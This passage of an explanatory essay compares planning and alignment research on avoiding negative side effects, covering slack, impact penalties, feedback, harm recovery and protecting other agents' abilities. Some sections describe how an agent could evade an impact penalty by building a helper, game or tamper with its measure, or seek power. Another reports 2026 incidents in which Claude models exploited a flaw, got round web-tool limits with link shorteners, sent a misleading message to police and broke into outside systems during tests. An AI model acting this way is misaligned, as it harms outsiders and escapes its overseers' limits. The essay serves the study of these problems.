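The straight route to the door costs 10, so a slack of 5 allows any route that costs up to 15. The robot takes the detour, which costs 14. With a slack of 3, the limit is 13, so the robot crosses the rug. Saisubramanian's slides about this work, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, use the same figures of 10 for the optimum and 5 for the slack.

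The general method for models of this kind enforces the limit one action at a time, allowing only actions that lose at most (1 − γ)δ of the task reward compared with the best action in that state. Over a long run, these losses can't add up to more than δ. This rule is stricter than a limit on the total loss. If γ is 0.95 and δ is 5, each action may lose only 0.25, so a robot that gives up several units at a single fork breaks the rule even if its total loss is within the slack.

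The agent can also calculate how much slack it needs. It solves the task normally, solves it again without any action that causes a negative side effect, and subtracts the first cost from the second. For the rug this is 14 − 10 = 4. If the task becomes impossible, as it would with a rug covering the whole floor, the slack is infinite and the user has to choose a limit. In most of the test problems where the agent could avoid harm, it needed slack of at most 15% of the task's cost. The rug detour needs 40%, so a robot with a standard slack of 15% would still soil the rug.

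In further tests, the researchers gave the agent between 40% and 100% of the slack it had calculated. Penalties tended to fall as the slack rose, while the cost of the task changed little. With some kinds of feedback, though, extra slack made no difference, because the agent hadn't learned enough about the harm to use it.

The λ of an impact penalty sets the penalty for each unit of change, whereas slack limits how much worse the robot may do on the whole task to avoid side effects. Suppose that crossing the rug leaves only a faint mark, with a deviation of 0.01 instead of 1/2. With λ at 10, the robot crosses, because crossing saves 4 and adds a penalty of only 0.1. With a slack of 5, it still makes the detour, because it will use all of its slack, if necessary, for even the smallest reduction in harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues recognised this problem. They described an agent that might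 double its slack from 25% to 50% of the task's value to remove a last penalty of 3, and thought that many users would not want it to.

The budget also stays the same when the harm is severe. A robot with a slack of 5 won't accept an extra cost of 6 to avoid ruining every rug in the house, whereas a penalty with a fixed λ would usually grow with the damage. In return, slack limits how much the robot can sacrifice its task to avoid side effects. With a slack of 5, it never takes a route that costs more than 15, whereas with a high enough λ it may accept a detour that costs 1,400, because nobody has set a limit beforehand.

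False objections matter less under slack for the same reason. If the robot wrongly believes that some bare floor is off limits, it wastes at most 5 going round it. Under an impact-style weighted penalty, the waste depends on the size of the false penalty. Slack does not protect in this way against objections that people forget to make.

An owner can probably say "no more than five extra minutes" more easily than they can choose a penalty for lost reachability. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly justified their choice by saying that a weight between the two objectives takes a lot of tuning. They admitted that choosing the right slack is also hard, because it requires a good understanding of the trade-off, and suggested showing the user what the agent would do with several slack values.

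The second objective in this ordering could be an impact penalty rather than come from feedback. Under relative reachability, for example, the straight route has a deviation of 1/2 and the detour has none, so a robot with a slack of 5 would go round the rug without anyone choosing λ or objecting to stains. The penalty would still count harmless changes along with harmful ones.

### What users say they would accept

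These methods assume that users will give feedback and tolerate some delay. To test this, Saisubramanian and co-workers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, for a preliminary questionnaire. They invited 300 of them to complete two surveys and obtained 183 valid responses to each. One was about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and the other was about a self-driving car that drives fast over potholes or brakes harshly at stop signs.

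Respondents were willing to tolerate mild to moderate side effects, but they wanted the system to reduce them as far as possible. Their tolerance varied with the severity of the effects. They were generally willing to let the system take longer, more so for the car than for the vacuum cleaner. Saisubramanian attributed this difference to familiarity, since human drivers also go out of their way to avoid a bumpy road.

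People were also willing to help by giving feedback, marking out areas where the system could operate safely or rearranging the surroundings. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) takes the last approach, in which a person might move a rug by hand. This can be a better use of their time when feedback takes a lot of effort to give.

The survey supports the basic assumption behind slack, that people will trade some performance for less harm. It is weaker evidence that they will give enough feedback, because agreeing in a questionnaire to help a robot takes much less effort than answering 500 questions about it, and some of the simulated experiments used 7,000. The survey also covered only nuisances to the system's own user, and a passenger who accepts a slower ride to avoid potholes may not accept one to avoid splashing pedestrians.

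### Why alignment researchers ask for less

Alignment researchers want a general penalty because people can't foresee every harm. This limits what an agent can learn by asking people questions, as well as what it can learn from lists of harms they write. For example, a question about a rug is useful only if somebody has thought of rugs, or if the agent has a feature for rugs that its user understands.

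They also want to save people's time. In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues set out to "alleviate the burden on the reward designer" by generating the penalty automatically. Zhang and colleagues worried about the burden on the user, who has to answer questions in each new building. A designer can save time by setting λ and a baseline once for every customer, but the robot will then treat a rug the same way whether its owner treasures it or plans to throw it away.

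The designer's choices of baseline, deviation measure and λ determine whether the robot goes around the rug, just as an answer from its owner would. But those choices are harder for the owner to see or dispute.

One way to ask less of people is to have the agent infer their preferences from the state in which it finds the world, as Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this method assumes that people have typically arranged an environment to suit themselves, so an agent can learn what they want before it starts to act. The method addresses a weakness of impact penalties, which may discourage good side effects along with bad ones.

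For example, suppose the robot sees a clean rug and initially thinks it equally likely that the household protects the rug or doesn't care about it. A household that doesn't care would soil it on half of all trips to the door, while one that protects it never would. If the rug is still clean after five trips, there was only a 1 in 32 chance of that happening in a household that doesn't care. The probability that the household protects the rug therefore rises from 50% to 32/33, or about 97%. After a single trip, it would be only 67%.

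Amodei and colleagues had argued that random changes are usually bad, pointing out that most rooms are tidy. Here, the same observation becomes evidence about how people want particular objects kept. An impact penalty measured from the starting state would protect a clean rug and an old coffee stain equally, whereas an agent that reasons about how the stain got there need not protect it. But the inference depends on how people have been using the room and for how long. A rug that arrived this morning would be clean even if its owner didn't care about keeping it clean, and the state of a flooded office mostly reflects the flood rather than what its occupants want.

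### Asking later

People can also state their wishes after the agent has begun, as in the 2022 paper by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli on side effect regularization. This way they don't have to list what matters beforehand, but they must estimate when they will correct the agent and how likely they are to reveal each possible goal.

The agent's caution depends strongly on the expected time until correction. If the owner will be away for a hundred steps on average, the paper's formula gives a λ of only about 0.01. The agent is therefore least careful about its options when nobody will check on it for a long time, and an owner who returns from a long trip may be unhappy with the damage.

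The feedback methods of Saisubramanian and colleagues also get their information late, but they don't keep the agent cautious in the meantime. A robot that has never received an objection to crossing the rug will cross it. This is tolerable when the harm is mild and somebody will notice and report it. If the first stain is permanent, an agent that keeps its options open or asks for permission first protects the owner better.

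People can also say what they want after harm has occurred. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how an agent should repair damage it has done on a computer. In their opening example, an agent installs a routine software update from the vendor's official server. The server has been compromised, and the update makes the computer part of an attack on other machines. The agent could cut the network connection and stop the malicious program, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. These remedies differ in speed, thoroughness and how much further disruption they cause.

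Li and colleagues required the agent to finish in a safe state and, among the ways of getting there, to choose the one that people would rate most highly. If τ is the sequence of states and actions and R(τ) is its rating, the agent should choose the policy that maximises

E[R(τ)], provided that the last state in τ is safe.

To find out what people value, researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of recovery plans and explain their preferences. They drew eight criteria from the 40 responses: how thorough the plan is, how well it focuses on the core problem, how likely it is to work, how fast it is, whether it prevents a recurrence, whether it avoids new harm, how well it communicates, and how far it respects the user's choices. In a larger study, 230 people compared 1,130 pairs of plans. These participants tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even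 when those were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence.

Preferences also depended on the situation. Communication and respect for the user's choices both counted for more in scenarios about mental-health support, but communication counted for less in scenarios about social media engagement. Giving each criterion a fixed weight would miss these differences.

Li and colleagues trained a model on the comparisons and used it to choose among an agent's recovery plans. They tested it on BackBench, their set of 50 tasks in which an agent must recover from a harmful state on a real Ubuntu system, for instance by restoring files or removing a malicious process. Based on human judges' preferences, the resulting recoveries scored 45 Elo points higher than those of an agent that worked from the written criteria and 120 points higher than those of an ordinary agent. On the usual Elo scale,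 these gaps correspond to winning about 56% and 67% of head-to-head comparisons.

The judges often disagreed. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that good recovery involves value judgments without a single right answer, and they left tailoring repairs to individual users for later work. Any method that learns one penalty from many people's feedback faces the same problem, since the average may match nobody's preferences.

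One advantage of asking users about repairs, instead of asking about side effects in advance, is that they can see the damage. But someone or something has to notice the harm first. Li and colleagues assumed a perfect detector so that they could study recovery separately. Some harm also has no good repair. An agent can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but it can't make a recipient forget a leaked document.

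## How capable the agent is assumed to be

Planning researchers usually assume that the damage an agent causes is bearable and that the agent can't outwit its owner. Under these assumptions, a robot that stains the rug can learn from its owner's complaint. Many alignment researchers have a more capable agent in mind and make neither assumption.

### Too harmful to ignore, too mild for a recall

The agents in planning papers are typically vacuum cleaners, box-pushing robots and cars. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues described side effects ranging from mild ones, which people can largely ignore, to safety-critical failures, which force the maker to suspend the system. They conjectured that many fall in between, such as a car splashing pedestrians. The line between these intermediate side effects and safety-critical failures is blurred. For example, another car in the survey swerved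 left and right several times to locate itself in its lane and rarely prompted the driver to take over, which could cause panic on a hilly road.

The researchers thought these moderate harms were common but often overlooked, for two reasons. Discussions of side effects had tended to highlight catastrophes, although makers generally design and test their systems carefully to prevent those before release. Also, the only remedy for a lesser harm is often to withdraw the product and develop a new version, which is hard to justify for something as minor as a puddle. The second reason is more convincing, because alignment researchers may have talked about catastrophes, but their experiments involved everyday things such as vases, boxes and sushi.

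Putting the agent's task first is acceptable only because the problem is restricted to moderate harms. The detour exceeds the box-pushing robot's slack of 3, so the robot goes straight whatever is in the way. If it runs over a rug, the owner has to pay for cleaning. But a larger penalty wouldn't protect a sleeping child in its path, because the robot rules out the detour before it compares side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore called their method unsuitable for safety-critical harms. Learning from objections is also unsuitable for these harms unless the robot learns in a simulator, because someone has to be hurt before anyone objects.

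They took a similar view of the alignment methods. After comparing ten approaches, including relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward, they concluded that these generally target harms that are significant but not safety-critical. That fairly describes the experiments, but some developers of impact penalties hoped for much more.

### The hope of safety without full alignment

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, began with an AI that has to filter spam from an email account. A weak AI will sort the messages, but a very powerful one might stop the spam by shutting down the internet. Designers can add safety clauses to the goal, but a more capable AI needs more of them. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed instead giving the AI a general aversion to changing the world, so that "many otherwise unsafe goals become safe even with a very powerful AI".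 The spam-filtering AI would then filter a few more messages and otherwise leave things alone.

They capped the reward for the task but not the penalty, so that the AI could never justify a huge impact by a huge gain. To measure impact, they suggested describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. These quantities needn't matter in themselves. The hope was that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. If X means that the AI is switched on and V is one possible set of values for all the quantities, one version of the penalty is

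R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

A measure like this can miss a large change. Suppose there are 30 independent yes-or-no quantities, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". There are about a billion possible sets of values, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI takes control of one quantity and always makes it "no", half of the sets become impossible and the other half become twice as likely, so no probability changes by more than about one in a billion. R is almost zero even though the AI completely controls a quantity that used to be random. Adding up the differences, instead of taking only the largest, would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum only as an example and mentioned that softer versions might work, but a powerful optimiser would search for gaps like this one.

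Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described the aim as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, and a rule such as "have little impact" may be easier to specify. An AI that follows the rule may not do quite what people want, but it should avoid catastrophes such as turning the Earth into paperclips, which Krakovna regarded as a side effect of making paperclips. Naiff and Goel likewise assumed that the agent might have both the ability and a reason to cause an existential catastrophe, and asked how to make it choose not to.

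A rule for limiting impact may not be much simpler than the values it replaces. Krakovna largely agreed with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, that an impact measure can't be useful if it ignores what people value. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, compared a butterfly that alters next year's weather with someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. Both have large effects, but people care mainly about the second. Krakovna suggested including human preferences in the features that the measure uses or the weights on different options, but was unsure whether this would be easier than learning human values in general. One possible advantage was that people might find a separate low-impact term easier to interpret.

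### What better prediction changes

Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. They thought this should count as low impact, because any small thing could have decided such a close election. It does count as low impact under their measure as long as the AI can't foresee the outcome, because its forecasts with and without the apricots are then about the same. They saw this limit on the AI's foresight as helpful, because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones.

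An AI that can predict how breakfast will affect someone's vote can foresee its effect on the election, and could also use breakfast to choose the winner. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that if the penalty ignores such butterfly effects, an agent can use them to achieve large changes, but that penalising them creates other strange incentives. Krakovna tentatively suggested making agents easier to understand, so that someone would notice the AI serving apricots to a voter who wanted biscuits and ask why. Krakovna did not know whether this would work.

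*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* argued against limiting what the agent can predict, because an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them. The paper also pointed out that an advanced agent might benefit from changing the features it uses to describe the world. If it did, its designers would no longer control how finely it measures its impact.

A similar problem arises if the AI can rewrite itself. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates. If the designers carelessly define those estimates as the output of a particular box, the AI can tamper with the box. An AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to share that commitment, but Armstrong and Levinstein did not find this argument fully reassuring.

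### Building a second agent

The Alignment Forum's entry *low impact* illustrates the danger with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep refilling a cauldron that is already full. The entry expresses the hope that a low-impact agent would fill the cauldron with as little disturbance as possible. But most of the damage in the story comes from the extra broomsticks, and a penalty on one agent's impact may not cover what a second agent does.

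The loophole is easy to see with AUP, which penalises changes in the agent's own ability to earn auxiliary rewards. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that the rug is clean, worth 100 in total after discounting, and λ is 5. The penalty for crossing the rug is then about 5, so the robot prefers the detour at 14. Now suppose the robot can also build a helper.

1. The robot considers a helper that will push the box across the rug and cannot be stopped. Building it would destroy the robot's ability to keep the rug clean, so the penalty is again about 5.
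2. It considers a helper that waits for one step and then crosses the rug unless the robot tells it not to. After building this one, the robot could still earn the full 100 by giving the order. Its ability hasn't changed, so the penalty is 0.
3. The robot builds the second helper and never gives the order. It does nothing, which has no penalty by definition, and the helper soils the rug.
4. From then on the rug is dirty whether the robot acts or not, so the stepwise baseline shows no difference.

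The box reaches the door and the rug is ruined, but the robot receives no penalty because AUP measures what the robot could do, and the robot could have called the helper off. If waiting doesn't lower the robot's score, this is its best plan whenever building the helper lowers the score by less than 14. A more capable agent could use the same trick with a helper that copies itself or takes over a factory.

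Inaction rollouts are a partial answer. If the robot has to simulate doing nothing for the next 20 steps, the simulation will show the helper crossing the rug, and the robot will be penalized when it builds the helper. But if the helper waits for 21 steps, the rollout ends before the crossing and the robot avoids the penalty. Longer rollouts catch longer delays, but they also require the robot to predict further ahead.

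Another answer is to compare the world with one where the robot has done nothing from the start. The stain then counts against the robot at every later step, whoever made it. This protects the rug, but it doesn't stop a helper that seizes control without destroying anything. Relative reachability penalises only lost options, and an obedient helper in charge of a power station gives the robot more options. The people who used to run the station lose options, but the measure doesn't count those. AUP also penalises gains, so it would penalise the robot for having a helper that obeys every order, but not for having one that obeys only enough to leave the robot with the same abilities it would have had without a helper.

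Designers could instead treat the helper's abilities as the agent's own. They would then have to define a helper, which might be a new machine, a few lines added to an existing program or a person the agent has paid. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare whole worlds avoids this question, because it counts a helper's effects like any others. But they conceded that an agent already in control of the world could set every measured quantity to any value. Their penalty therefore has to deter the agent before it gains control.

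Armstrong and Levinstein met a related difficulty when they tried to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. In their example, a laser can deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each optimizes only for worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give the right number and still count as low impact. With both switched on, the laser hits. The scheme fails if the AIs can see each other, so they considered having each AI build a subagent that follows a general concept of low impact. But the subagent would have to learn the concept from cases where the other AI is off. "Nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits all those cases, and they found no easy way to rule out such concepts.

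Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), doubted even the simple version of the scheme. She argued that if people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they don't need the scheme, because they can ask a safe AI to solve the equations. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the coordinate it supplies may affect the world in a way nobody intended.

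Armstrong and Levinstein also worried that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They proposed making each AI indifferent to the others, but had no proof that further problems would not appear. They warned that people who keep patching an idea stop once nobody can think of another objection, which doesn't mean that the idea has become safe. These concerns don't matter for a vacuum cleaner, which can't build anything, so planning researchers lose little by ignoring them.

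### Later views of impact measures

By 2021, Krakovna had become cautious about using impact measures as a safeguard. Asked on AXRP how the research might do harm, Krakovna described developers who trust an impact measure that seems to work, and so deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI) without other precautions. The AGI then finds a way to game the measure, or the measure misses an important case. Krakovna also warned that if the incentive to interfere remains, an agent may try to control its surroundings so that people can't use up any options. The penalty, meant to limit a powerful agent's effects, would then give the agent a reason to seek power.

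Krakovna expected any good measure to include the agent's options in some form, but was much less sure about the baseline and thought there might be no elegant answer. SafeLife had been the most complex test so far. Nobody had yet shown that a penalty would make an agent avoid vases in a realistic simulated room, let alone handle the harder cases. Krakovna thought the main achievement was conceptual, because ideas such as interference help people see what they want from an agent and would be useful even if nobody ever built an impact measure into an AGI.

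Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) also make a narrower claim than Armstrong and Levinstein did, because their formula for λ assumes that people will later correct the agent's goal. That assumption is reasonable for a robot whose owner will be home by evening. It is less clear that overseers will manage to correct an agent more capable than they are, and the formula does not cover an agent that can make correction less likely.

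### Agents on the open web

Many agents in use in 2026 fit neither picture well, because they are far more general than a vacuum cleaner but people can still switch them off. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department about a homicide, "I may have information regarding this case", and left the name and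 contact fields blank.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. They are about as severe as the side effects planning researchers have in mind, which are tolerable and discovered only after an agent is deployed. Claude's behaviour is closer to what alignment researchers describe, because it got round a simple safeguard. The safeguard limited a web tool, and Claude used a link shortener, an outside service that the limit didn't cover. The second-agent loophole also relies on something outside the rule, though a link shortener, unlike a second agent, has no goals and can't take control of anything.

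Other incidents in the same year were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the real internet. This resembles the planning researchers' diagnosis, since the agent was working from a false description of its surroundings. That explanation fits less well with tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had enabled internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without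 their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the results don't show how often released models do such things.

These cases weaken the assumption in Saisubramanian and colleagues' survey that catastrophic failures can be left to testing before release. The assumption is reasonable for a car on a test track, where it can't splash the public, but an agent with web access can harm strangers during the test.

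An impact penalty might not have stopped the message to the police. Sending it is irreversible, but so is sending an honest enquiry, and a measure of the agent's options would barely distinguish the two. They differ in whether the message is true and whether anyone wanted it sent, which supports Shah's point about values. A penalty learned from feedback could tell them apart, but only after somebody had complained.

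The incidents don't settle the larger disagreement. None of them tested an impact penalty, and mostly minor harm from agents that people can still disconnect is weak evidence about agents that could prevent people from disconnecting them. The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and a later scan of roughly 481 million found no others as severe.

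Anthropic responded by changing the agent's surroundings. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders without anyone having to define impact or list every harm, but only if the connection is really off, and in the four break-ins it was already supposed to be off.

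## How concern for other agents' abilities passed between the two fields

Cutting an agent's web access protects outsiders by keeping the agent away from them, but a household robot has to work among people. The main impact penalties take little account of those people, because relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward all measure what the agent itself can still do. Klassen and colleagues gave the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still fetch the object, but shorter people can no longer use it.

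The robot's options are often a reasonable proxy for everyone else's. A broken vase is as useless to the robot as to its owner. The proxy fails when the robot can do things that people can't, or when both need the same object. Alignment researchers noticed this problem first but discussed it only informally. Planning researchers then developed the idea into definitions and algorithms, and some of them took it back to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error.

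### Why the penalties used the agent's own abilities

AUP started from people's abilities. In the 2018 post that introduced it, Turner, who writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout, suggested defining a bad impact as a "decrease in our ability to achieve our goals". AUP's formula could then have measured the goals that humanity can attain. Turner thought this was too complicated and used the goals the agent itself can attain as a proxy, adding that the proxy also led to better behaviour.

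The proxy has two advantages. The agent doesn't need to know what anyone else wants or can do, and the penalty discourages it from gaining power for itself. Turner had also found a problem with modelling other agents. If an agent isn't penalized for changes that others cause, it has a reason to get them to make changes it would be penalized for making itself.

Turner returned to the subject in a series of posts, *Reframing Impact* (2019), part of which deals with how agents affect each other. In a comment on one post, *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner complained that almost all earlier writing on impact had not acknowledged that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. Klassen and colleagues later credited the series with informally discussing other agents' attainable utilities.

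### Changing places with a cat

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) built an agent that considers one other agent by imagining itself in the other's place. They presented it at the same safety workshop as relative reachability.

Their agent uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. A second network learns a mixture of the agent's own prospects and the other agent's. To estimate the latter, the agent constructs an imaginary state in which the two have swapped places and uses its own Q to judge how good that state would be. If r is the reward, s′ the next state and s′ₛ the same state with the places swapped, the second network learns to predict

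β [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) γ max Q(s′ₛ, a′),

where each maximum is over the next action a′. The weight β is the agent's selfishness. At 1 the agent considers only itself, and at 0 only the other.

In the first test, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned a reward of 1 for each step it stayed in working order, and a collision harmed either the robot or the cat, depending on their positions. A harmed cat left the room, which removed the only danger to the robot. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. The less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

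In the second test, a robot and a person collected nine batteries. The first battery each agent took was worth 1 to that agent, the second 0.9, and so on. The robot would earn 5.4 by taking all nine, but if it took five and left four for the person, the two would earn 7.4 together. Their rewards were most equal when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the person.

Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded the swap, and the robot could imagine itself in the cat's place even when the cat was out of view. The method also assumes that both agents like the same things. They noted that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not enjoy it. They offered the method as a complement to impact penalties. It wouldn't solve the high-shelf problem, because the tall robot would imagine itself where the shorter person stands, still tall enough to reach the shelf.

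### Goals and plans that others can lose

Klassen, McIlraith, Muise and Xu brought concern for other agents' abilities into planning in 2022. They wrote that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward had inspired their work "at a high level", and that the main conceptual difference was that their planner could protect abilities other than its own. Planning researchers had already done some related work. In 2020, for example, Shvo and McIlraith studied an observer that tries to work out another agent's goal without spoiling any plan that agent might be following.

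The new planner carries out its plan, and then another agent acts. It doesn't negotiate with other agents or assume they will cooperate. Klassen and colleagues compared this to roommates who cook separately in a shared kitchen, each trying not to make things harder for whoever cooks next.

Besides fluent side effects, they defined two kinds that affect other agents:

- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards.
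- A policy side effect occurs when another agent could have reached a goal by following a particular policy, but that policy no longer works.

Suppose the robot moves a screwdriver from the workbench to a shelf that its owner can't reach. This is a goal side effect, because the owner can no longer get the screwdriver. If the robot puts it in a low drawer instead, the owner can still get it, but a fixed routine of going to the workbench will fail, so this is only a policy side effect. A goal side effect always comes with a policy side effect, because no policy can reach the goal any more.

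To compare plans, the designer supplies a set H of pairs, each consisting of a goal G and an agent i who might want to reach it. Each pair has a weight w. The goal side effect score of a plan is

Σ w(G, i) × [1 if agent i can no longer reach G, otherwise 0],

summed over all the pairs in H. The score for policies works in the same way. A weight can be the probability that this agent will pursue this goal next, in which case the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to obstruct the next agent. It can also express how important it is to leave somebody free to choose a goal, even one they probably won't choose.

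Klassen and colleagues illustrated the scores with a robot truck in the Canadian wilderness. The truck has to drive to a factory, but it leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If each goal has a weight of 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3, because the oil blocks all three goals.

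The truck can clean up to three squares. With one careful plan, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, so the score falls to 1. But oil covers the route the raccoon would have taken, so it has to find a new one. The plan therefore has a policy side effect score of 2, one for the beaver's route to the wood and one for the raccoon's route to the fountain.

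A planner that protected routes instead of goals reduced the policy score to 1. Its plan can block at most one goal, because every blocked goal also means a blocked route. This plan is as good as the first for the animals' goals, and the raccoon doesn't have to find a new route. The goal-protecting planner does not favor this plan because that planner ignores how the animals reach their goals.

### Turning side effects into costs

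Klassen and colleagues didn't need a new planning program. They rewrote each problem so that an existing planner, looking for the cheapest plan, would find the one with the fewest side effects. For fluent side effects, the rewritten problem works as follows:

1. The planner reaches the original goal with its usual actions, which cost nothing.
2. It then takes a special "end" action, after which it can't use any of the usual actions.
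3. For every fact that the goal doesn't mention, it has to record whether the fact changed. Recording "unchanged" is free, but the planner can do it only if the fact has its original value. Recording "changed" costs 1.
4. The new goal requires a record for every such fact.

The total cost of a plan equals the number of facts it has changed, so the cheapest plan has the fewest side effects.

To protect other agents' plans, the planner checks whether each plan would still work. It does this by regression, which means working backwards from a goal to the conditions that have to hold before each action. If φ is the set of facts needed after action a, and a doesn't delete any of them, the facts needed before it are

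(φ \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a).

Suppose the owner plans to walk from the door to the workbench and pick up the screwdriver. Before the walk, the owner must be at the door and the screwdriver at the workbench; before the pickup, both must be at the workbench. If the robot has put the screwdriver in a drawer, neither condition holds, so the planner has to record a broken plan and incur a penalty.

Protecting goals takes more work, because the planner has to check whether each agent can still reach its goal. Once the robot has finished, the planner saves the resulting state. It then searches for a way for the first agent to reach its goal from there, restores the saved state, and repeats this for the next pair in H. For each goal that it can't reach, it adds the pair's weight as a penalty. Klassen and colleagues proved that an optimal solution to each rewritten problem gives a plan with the lowest score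 for the original one.

### Results on twelve problems

They tested the method on the wildlife problem and 11 others adapted from standard planning benchmarks. Two of the storage problems were copies of a third with irrelevant objects added, and all three had the same numbers of side effects. In each cell below, the first number is for ordinary planning, the second is for the planner that changes the fewest facts, and the third, if present, is for the planner built to protect plans or goals.

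| Problem | Facts changed | Others' plans blocked | Others' goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17, 13 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Zenotravel a | 7, 5 | 4, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Zenotravel b | 5, 5 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Zenotravel c | 5, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Floortile a | 6, 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Floortile b | 5, 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Floortile c | 5, 1 | 8, 5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Storage a | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
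| Storage b | 8, 5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Storage c (and two copies) | 14, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |

Changing fewer facts did not reliably help other agents. In the wildlife problem, a plan that changed 13 facts instead of 17 still blocked every animal's goal. In Floortile a, the plan that changed fewer facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open.

The evidence is strongest for protecting plans. Counting the storage problem once, ordinary planning blocked 40 plans, planning to change the fewest facts blocked 33, and the planner built to protect plans blocked 11. There is less evidence for protecting goals, because ordinary planning blocked any goals in only three of the ten distinct problems, and in two of those, changing the fewest facts was enough to avoid this. Klassen and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about plan quality, because so much depends on the details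 of each problem.

Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning, which never needed more than half a second. The planner that protects goals spent between 14 and 97 seconds planning. Irrelevant objects added more time, because the program listed every possible action before rewriting the problem. In the storage problem with two duplicates of each object, finding the plan that changed the fewest facts took about 213 seconds, including the rewriting.

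### Back to reinforcement learning

The same group was already applying the idea to reinforcement learning. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) uses an MDP and a modified reward, as the alignment papers do, but it appeared at AAMAS, the conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, instead of a machine-learning conference. Both projects had workshop versions in 2021, so the idea moved between the formalisms within a year, largely because Klassen and McIlraith worked on both.

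The acting agent receives its usual reward at each step. When it finishes, it also receives a reward that depends on the state it leaves for others:

α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ F(s′).

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for its last step, s′ is the final state, and F measures how well others can do from there. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to how well others can do.

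The agent doesn't know exactly what others want, so it has a set of possible value functions. Each value function V gives the total reward that somebody can expect to earn from a state, and P(V) is its probability. Alamdari and colleagues proposed three ways of combining them:

- Expected return: Σ P(V) V(s′), the average over all the possibilities.
- Worst case: the lowest V(s′) among the value functions that have any chance of being correct.
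- No negative change: Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state, so that the agent loses reward for making things worse but gains nothing for making them better.

They compared the rules in a room where six agents enter one at a time, from different places, and all want to play with the same doll. The first agent must decide where to leave it. If it considers only its own future, it leaves the doll at its own door. Under the expected-return rule, it leaves the doll near most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it minimises the distance for the agent furthest away. Under the third rule, it puts the doll back where it found it, because any other place would be worse for one of the agents.

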